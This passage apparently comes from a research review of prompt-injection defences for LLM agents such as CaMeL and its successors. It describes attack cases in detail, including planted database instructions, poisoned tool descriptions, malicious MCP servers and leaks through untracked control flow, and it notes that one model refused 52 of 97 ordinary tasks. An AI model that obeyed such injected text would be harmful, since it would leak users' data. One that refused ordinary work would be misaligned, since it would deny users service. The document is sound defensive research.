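CaMeL also has to process more text than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output for the median AgentDojo task.

AgentDojo may overstate how well restrictive designs work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on more open-ended tasks. The best, Meta SecAlign, completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack but only 53.4% of the new ones. Because CaMeL's plans are fixed, it should be even less suited to open-ended tasks.

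### How well models resist unaided

Few people would accept CaMeL's drawbacks if newer models ignored injected instructions. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5, and none of 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5. But Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks with no attack present, so part of its resistance may have come from a general tendency to refuse.

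Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports worse results from a public contest in which participants made about 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model complied with some of the attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who posts the same message in thousands of places can succeed even at a low rate.

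A filter's score against a fixed list of attacks is probably a poor guide to how well it protects against attackers who adapt. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the filter PIGuard blocked every attack on the standard list but missed 28% of them after an automated attacker rewrote them.

Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent can make, withstood the same testing. Its advantage is that it doesn't have to recognise hostile wording.

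### Gaps in the tracking, and the successors of 2026

CaMeL's guarantees depend on the interpreter tracking every value correctly, but Garby and colleagues found cases where it doesn't. For example, a program might set a variable called `rich` to true, change it to false if the account balance is low, and send an email if `rich` is still true. When the balance is high, the line that changes `rich` never runs, so the interpreter doesn't mark the variable as secret. CaMeL then allows the email, which reveals that the balance is high. If the program had tested the balance directly before sending, CaMeL would have blocked the email.

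Secrets can also leak through the loop that asks the planning model to try again after an error. This loop runs outside the tracked program. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal it one bit at a time.

An honest planning model would seldom write such programs by accident. The leaks matter more if an attacker can influence the planning model.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, in a small programming language whose tracking rules they checked with the proof software Lean. Randori's program can explicitly declare an untrusted value acceptable, and a reviewer can see that declaration. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking attempts, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both using the false payment file. But nothing forces the planning model to make such declarations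 sparingly, and the proofs offer no protection when the program wrongly accepts a value.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. A company could require, for example, its incident team's approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of its possible steps, and a checking tool searches the map for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives the path as feedback and tries again. CaMeL applies its own policies to one call at a time, so it might catch the missing approval only after hours of work. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

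Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL agents can be unsafe together even when each is safe alone. Their test had a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator treated this text as data. The coordinator then put its summary into a request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as a user's instruction. The resulting program sent both the Slack message and the email.

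In their extension, multi-CaMeL, each request between agents consists of an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter refuses to run a request if the instruction contains anything derived from a tool's output. The average success rate of attacks across five models fell from 12.9% with no defence to 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and to zero with multi-CaMeL. This kind of rule would address the attacks Mohiuddin called protocol pivoting, as long as every agent in the chain applied it.

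When an agent operates a computer through its screen, its plan has to cover in advance what may appear there. The design in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, but an advertisement can still imitate a cookie notice and make the agent follow the part of its plan for dismissing such notices. This lets the attacker choose when the agent takes an action that is already in the plan.

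Several related designs are less strict about planning. *CARI* (2026) mentions FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity, which attach security labels to an agent's data, and IsolateGPT, which runs untrusted extensions in separate contexts. *AgentSys* found that IsolateGPT, like CaMeL, stopped every attack but lost more than half of the ordinary work.

### What CaMeL assumes about tools

All the attacks so far put hostile text in something the agent reads while it works. A supply-chain attacker can instead supply one of the parts that CaMeL trusts. Peters-Gill and colleagues say these include tool descriptions, which the planning model uses to write its program. Nikolaou and colleagues say CaMeL also trusts the system prompt and the output of some tools.

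CaMeL relies on tool descriptions more than an ordinary agent does. An ordinary agent can call a tool and read the result, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code for a result it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add each tool's exact output format to its description. If the server's publisher writes these descriptions, the planning model depends on more of the publisher's text.

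Invariant Labs used a poisoned tool description to redirect email to an attacker. If CaMeL's planning model followed that description, it would write the attacker's address into the program. CaMeLoT labels fixed values in a program as trusted, on the reasonable assumption that the planning model took them from the user. A policy requiring a trusted recipient would then approve the address, although it would have blocked the same address if it had come from the meeting notes. A policy that checks recipients against a list of approved contacts would still block it, as would one that limits who may read the content.

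This follows from the design, though no published test of CaMeL seems to have tried it. For similar systems, *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences against poisoned tool descriptions that tried to make the agent misuse a different tool. Attacks still succeeded at high rates against all five, including Progent. Progent uses a model to write its security rules, and the researchers worded some descriptions to mislead that model. Progent had worked well against hostile tool results, but it did much worse when the hostile text arrived before the rules were written.

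*TRUSTDESC* (2026) proposes generating each tool's description from its code instead of accepting the publisher's text. This would remove the false claim about email addresses, but the method assumes that the code isn't openly malicious, and users can't examine a remote server's code.

CaMeL can't verify what a tool does after it is called. With `postmark-mcp`, the program would pass the right recipient and text, the policy would correctly approve them, and the server would still send its hidden copy of the email. A local server could also read the user's files without any call for the interpreter to check. CaMeL does limit what a malicious remote server receives, because a policy can keep private data out of the arguments sent to it.

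*MCP-DPT* (2026) notes that malicious servers can also return false output in a valid format, leading an agent to a wrong decision. If the operator has marked a staff directory as trusted, and a compromised directory server returns the attacker's address as Bob's, the agent sends the document to the attacker without violating any policy.

The damage from an altered chat template depends on which model has it. If the planning model has it, the attacker's hidden instruction can influence the whole program. The interpreter still applies its policies to each call, but a hostile program could exploit the gaps that Garby and colleagues found.

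In the quarantined model, the same template can produce only false values and misleading text. Willison suggests running this model on the user's own computer, because it can be smaller than the planning model and because running it locally would keep private documents away from an outside company. A user who does this should review the model's template. But if one of the two models has to come from a less trusted source, it is safer for that to be the quarantined model.

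### Simpler limits

Most developers don't use an agent like CaMeL, but they can apply some of its restrictions separately. The cases in earlier sections give an idea of what each restriction would achieve.

| Measure | Harm it would prevent or reduce | Harm it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions for different servers | A fact-of-the-day server redirecting WhatsApp messages | The hidden copies from `postmark-mcp` |
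| Narrow credentials | Control of every LiteLLM repository through one token | Misuse of a permission that the tool really needs |
| Blocking traffic to unknown addresses | A password stealer sending data to a new domain | A leak through Slack's link previews |
| Asking the user before each call | A wrong recipient that the user notices | A copy that the server adds after the call |
| Keeping private data, untrusted content and outside communication apart | The theft of passwords through ContextCrush | The deletion of files in the same attack |

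Separating servers is the most direct defense against a poisoned tool description, because the description can't affect another server's tool if the model never sees the two together. But separation also prevents useful combinations of tools, such as reading a customer's record and then writing an email about it.

Shi and colleagues' defence, Tool-Guard, tries to avoid this by separating tools only when something looks wrong. Before each call, a model checks whether the action fits the user's request and whether the arguments come from the request or earlier results. Neither check uses the tool descriptions. If a call fails a check, Tool-Guard puts the tool on a separate list and asks the planning model for the next step twice, once with each list. It can do the same for whole MCP servers.

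In tests with GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard reduced the success rate of poisoned descriptions from 10.3% to zero, though an attacker who repeatedly adjusted the wording raised the rate to 2.1%. The agent took about 3.7 times as long with Tool-Guard. Because the checks rely on a model's judgement, they don't offer the kind of guarantee a fixed rule does.

For a simple job, a developer can isolate untrusted text without CaMeL. Willison describes an agent that finds this month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and answers only yes or no. If the sub-agents have no other tools, a hostile file can influence whether it is sent, but it can't change the recipient or affect the other files.

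User confirmation is the weakest of the measures when an agent asks for it often. Debenedetti and colleagues share this concern, since CaMeL relies on the user when a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing message when he was tired from travelling. Narrow credentials avoid this problem because the outside service enforces them whatever the agent or the user decides. They help against all three supply-chain attacks, but only by limiting the damage. An email server's credential might cover sending but not reading, so a malicious server could copy new messages but not search old ones.

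Willison calls the combination in the last row the "lethal trifecta". An agent that lacks any one of the three has no private data to steal, no untrusted instructions to follow or no way to send the data out. People may apply this rule only to web pages and messages and overlook the tools themselves. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a test server with a useful tool for reading documentation and another called `send_feedback`. The description claimed that the company's IT team needed certain information, and told the agent to collect it with its other tools and submit it as feedback. A remote server from an unknown publisher can therefore supply both the untrusted content and the outside communication, so anyone who connects one should keep private data out of that session.
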